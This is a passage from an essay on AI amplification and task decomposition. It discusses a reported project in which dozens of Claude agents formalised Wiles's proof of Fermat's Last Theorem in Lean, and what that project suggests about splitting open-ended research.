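Amplification can work even when collaboration is inefficient, so Kim's and Tran's comparisons are stricter than necessary. They still matter because a developer could instead spend the extra computation on letting one copy think longer, then train X on the result. If that works equally well, the remaining reason to split the work is that a person can judge the parts more easily than the whole.

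### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, rewrote a version of his proof in Lean so that a computer could check every step. The run lasted from 7 to 17 August, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

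According to Anthropic, the agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, which has 13 million lines. They produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that links mathematical statements through Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). The statements form a graph, although DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, describes them as a unified tree. Many theorems can rely on the same lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one), and in a graph the agents have to prove that lemma only once. In a pure tree, they would have to prove it again on every branch that used it.

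A small example shows how exact statements make the parts of a proof independent. Suppose that you want to prove that no square number leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 4. You could divide the proof into two lemmas:

1. If $n$ is even, $n^2$ leaves a remainder of 0.
2. If $n$ is odd, $n^2$ leaves a remainder of 1.

One worker can prove the lemma about even numbers without knowing what it is for, and another can prove the lemma about odd numbers without seeing the first worker's proof. A third can show that the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved either of them. Each lemma states everything that the other workers may rely on, so they don't have to read or interpret each other's notes. Prove2Me kept statements and proofs in separate files, and agents used the graph of statements to decide what to prove next.

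Lean also stops errors in proofs from spreading, because it rejects any proof with a gap. This includes gaps in the step that combines the lemmas, where Ought's judges made many of their mistakes. A worker who fails 99 times and succeeds once wastes computation but passes no errors up the tree, so accuracy doesn't decline with depth. If a worker states a false lemma, such as that odd squares leave a remainder of 3, nobody will be able to prove it. This wastes the time spent trying and any work on theorems that depended on it.

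Lean can't check whether a statement means what people intended. This is easy for people to check for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic's team used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. Mistakes in the definitions of more advanced concepts used in the proof couldn't make the final theorem false, since Lean checks the whole proof.

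### Who chose the splits

Mathematicians who had already solved the problem made the most important choices, those at the top levels of the decomposition. The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof, and the plan's three main parts closely matched the original. The Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng, who helped build Prove2Me, occasionally gave instructions about priorities, such as finishing a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. Published proofs leave out much of what Lean requires, so the agents had to define the necessary concepts and find thousands of smaller steps. They therefore did H's job at the lower levels.

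Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to do the same formalisation. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalisation can now do. The result is similarly weak evidence on whether short-lived workers could have invented Wiles's proof, the kind of question Yudkowsky asked about Hessian-free optimisation.

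Anthropic also quotes Buzzard as expecting such techniques to root out errors in published mathematics, and some published proofs are far longer than Wiles's. For example, the classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical structures that describe symmetry. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* put its proof at 15,000 pages in 1985.

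The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Barnes and Christiano worry about long arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate. Writing out every step for a computer to check locates such flaws, but it only works when someone can write out every step, and there is no equivalent of Lean for arguments about icebergs or transit policy.

The Fermat project doesn't establish that splitting the work caused its success, because Anthropic reports no comparison with a single agent using the same model, tokens and tools. The failed attempts come closest to such a comparison, but the move to Prove2Me added faster checking and ordinary-language descriptions that helped agents find and reuse earlier theorems, as well as the graph of statements. In a smaller experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions worked together through Prove2Me and took three days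 to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The Fermat project shows that dozens of agents can combine thousands of results when a program checks each one, and its failed attempts suggest that the agents needed a good shared record of the work to do it.

### Open-ended research

In open-ended research, nobody knows beforehand how best to divide the work, because the result of one experiment often changes which experiment is worth doing next. A subtask such as "find out why training became unstable" also has no exact criterion for what counts as an answer, and a plausible wrong answer can mislead everyone who builds on it.

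Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps, or would take an impractical amount of computation to divide. Neither their puzzle nor the Fermat project could settle this, because people already knew how to solve both problems.

None of these tests compared different ways of dividing open-ended research, so they don't show that formal proofs split well and research does not. Novelty alone probably doesn't prevent work from being split, since Anthropic contrasts its Fermat project with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis that did produce new mathematics. But a proof either holds or fails in that work too, and agents can test parts of an argument in Lean as they go. A team of agents investigating why a model's training became unstable has no such check on its answers.
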